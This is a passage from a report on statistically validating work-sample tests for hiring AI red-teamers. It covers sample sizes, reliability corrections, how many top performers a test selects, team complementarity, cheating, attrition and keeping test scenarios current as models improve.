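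The researchers should report the uncorrected correlations first. If they then correct for noise in the performance scores, they should cautiously use the higher of two plausible reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.28 with a reliability of 0.80 but 0.35 with a reliability of 0.50. Sackett and colleagues recommend measuring reliability by agreement between raters for ratings, and by consistency over time for objective counts. In this study, the researchers could compare people's results on two of the products with their results on the other two.

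### How many people the study needs

A study has 80 percent power if it has an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant result when the correlation is real. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number of people needed is approximately:

people = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a correlation (r) of 0.20, z is 0.2027 and the answer is about 194. Noisy performance scores raise the number needed.

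| Reliability of performance scores | People needed if the true correlation is 0.20 | People needed if it is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 194 | 70 |
| 0.80 | 243 | 88 |
| 0.50 | 390 | 142 |
| 0.25 | 783 | 286 |

Most people will find very few novel failures, so a count of them could easily fall in the last row. This is a good reason to make distinct failures the main outcome, even though many employers care more about novel ones.

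Incremental validity is harder to detect. If the work sample has a validity of 0.33, the creativity test has a validity of 0.20, and the two correlate at 0.20, adding the creativity test raises the validity of the forecast from 0.33 to 0.36. Detecting that improvement would take about 373 people if performance scores were perfectly reliable and about 478 if their reliability were 0.80. At $70 an hour, the lower end of the pay in Mercor's later advertisement, 480 people working 60 hours each would cost about $2 million.

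Few companies could run such a study alone. A company with 30 red-teamers would have only a 43 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.33. Schmidt and colleagues (1993) argue that results from small workplace studies vary too widely by chance alone to establish a test's validity in that workplace. Even with 194 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.33.

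Several companies could pool their data if their red-teamers do similar work. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which US agencies adopted in 1978, allow employers to group jobs with substantially the same major tasks. Pooling would make statistical sense even without the guidelines, which are losing their official role. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the rules for federal hiring stopped referring to them on July 31, 2026, although agencies must still use job-related procedures. The law firm Ogletree reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces discrimination law, plans to rescind them.

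### What a correlation buys

Suppose an employer hires the top fifth of applicants on a test, and both test scores and performance follow bell curves. The calculation below shows how many of the best 5 percent of performers the employer would hire.

The cutoff for the top fifth is 0.84 standard deviations above the average test score. If the correlation is 0.33, people who perform two standard deviations above average have test scores with a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.94, in the same units. About 42 percent of them pass the cutoff. The second column averages this chance over everyone in the best 5 percent.

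| Correlation | Share of the best 5% hired | Number hired of the 10 best among 200 applicants | Average performance of everyone hired, in standard deviations above the applicants' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 33% | 3.3 | 0.28 |
| 0.33 | 43% | 4.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 68% | 6.8 | 0.84 |

The last column rises in direct proportion to the correlation, which is why Schmidt and Hunter (1998) call predictive validity the most important practical property of a hiring method. A test with a validity of 0.20 can be worth giving if it is cheap, but the employer using it in this example would reject six or seven of the ten best applicants. Adding the creativity test to the work sample, as in the earlier example, would raise the share of the best performers hired from 43 to about 45 percent.

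These figures are less reliable when results are very unequal. Suppose the logarithms of the number of failures each person finds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, so that the best 5 percent of people find 44 percent of all failures. A test that correlates at 0.33 with the logarithms will correlate at only 0.17 with the counts. An employer who used 0.17 in the calculation would expect to hire 31 percent of the best performers, when the true figure is 43 percent. As with the bug bounty counts, analysing logarithms or ranks avoids this mistake but doesn't show how much more the best people find.

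A test may also separate weak red-teamers from average ones but not good ones from the best, and a single correlation would not reveal this. The researchers could count how many of the best red-teamers had scored in the top fifth on the test, but the best 5 percent of 480 participants is only 24 people. If 10 of them had scored that high, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would be about 25 to 61 percent.

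### Why the best individuals may not make the best team

An employer that hires several red-teamers wants the group to find as many different failures as possible. In an invented example, red-teamer A finds ten failures. B finds six, five of which A also finds. C finds four that neither A nor B finds.

| Red-teamer | Failures found | Failures nobody else finds | Credit if finders share it equally |
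|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

A and B have the highest individual totals, but together they find only 11 failures, while A and C find 14. If the credit for each failure is divided among the people who found it, C scores higher than B. A test that accurately predicted individual totals would lead the employer to choose A and B, the weaker pair.

With hundreds of participants, sharing credit equally would make common failures count for almost nothing. The researchers could instead form thousands of random imaginary teams of three, calculate how many failures each person adds on average, and check whether any test predicts that number. C's advantage also depends on how serious the four failures are, since four harmless oddities would matter less than one serious failure from B.

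All applicants probe the same chatbots, so an employer could compare the failures they find and might use the work sample to choose people who find different ones. But each person will find only a few failures in an hour, so much of the overlap will depend on luck. The follow-up data would show whether two people who found different failures in the work sample keep finding different ones.

### What can go wrong

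Participants may share the answers to the work sample. If this raised the scores of a random tenth of them by two standard deviations, a correlation of 0.33 would fall to about 0.28. The researchers should prepare several versions and check whether scores rise over the weeks of testing. They can publish the format but keep the weaknesses private. Dziemian and colleagues released the software for running their scenarios but kept most of the successful attacks private.

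People may also improve just by taking the work sample twice. To measure this, a random half of the participants could take a second version a week later. If their second scores predict the follow-up better than their first scores do, an employer should give every applicant a full practice session. If practice raises scores without improving prediction, the employer should at least make sure everyone has had the same amount of practice.

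AI help is harder to exclude from six weeks of paid work than from a supervised creativity test, so the researchers could give everyone the same AI assistant for both the work sample and the follow-up, and record how people use it. They should also run the assistant on the same products without human help, so that they can count the failures that only people found.

Some participants will leave before the end, and if a quarter do, the researchers must recruit about 640 people to finish with 480. Recruiting more people won't solve the problem if those who find little are the most likely to leave, because the remaining group will be too similar. Weekly pay and a bonus for finishing would help, and the researchers should report whether test scores predict who leaves. Distress could also make people leave. Feffer and colleagues read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing their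 AI attacker's results. A study could avoid most such material by concentrating on failures such as wrong refunds and leaked addresses.

Even a well-protected work sample becomes outdated as models improve. When Dziemian and colleagues tested a set of successful attacks from their contest on two generations of Google's models, about 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 16 percent worked on Gemini 3 Pro. If an employer always used the latest model, the same tasks would become harder, so it could not compare this year's applicants with last year's. Continuing to use an old model would keep the difficulty constant, but the task would gradually become less like the job, and more people would learn what works on that model.

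A compromise is to replace some of the scenarios every few months and keep the rest for one more round. If new applicants do about as well as earlier ones on the shared scenarios, any difference in scores on the new scenarios probably comes from how hard those scenarios are. Dziemian and colleagues plan to run their contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models, which would supply replacements.

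Each new version may also predict performance better or worse than the last, and few employers could repeat the full study. Sackett and colleagues point to a method that combines a small local study with earlier evidence. Suppose the validity of earlier versions averaged 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the new version has a correlation of 0.10 among 50 people, the combined estimate is about 0.25. The employer would have some reason to trust the new version less, but not enough to abandon it.
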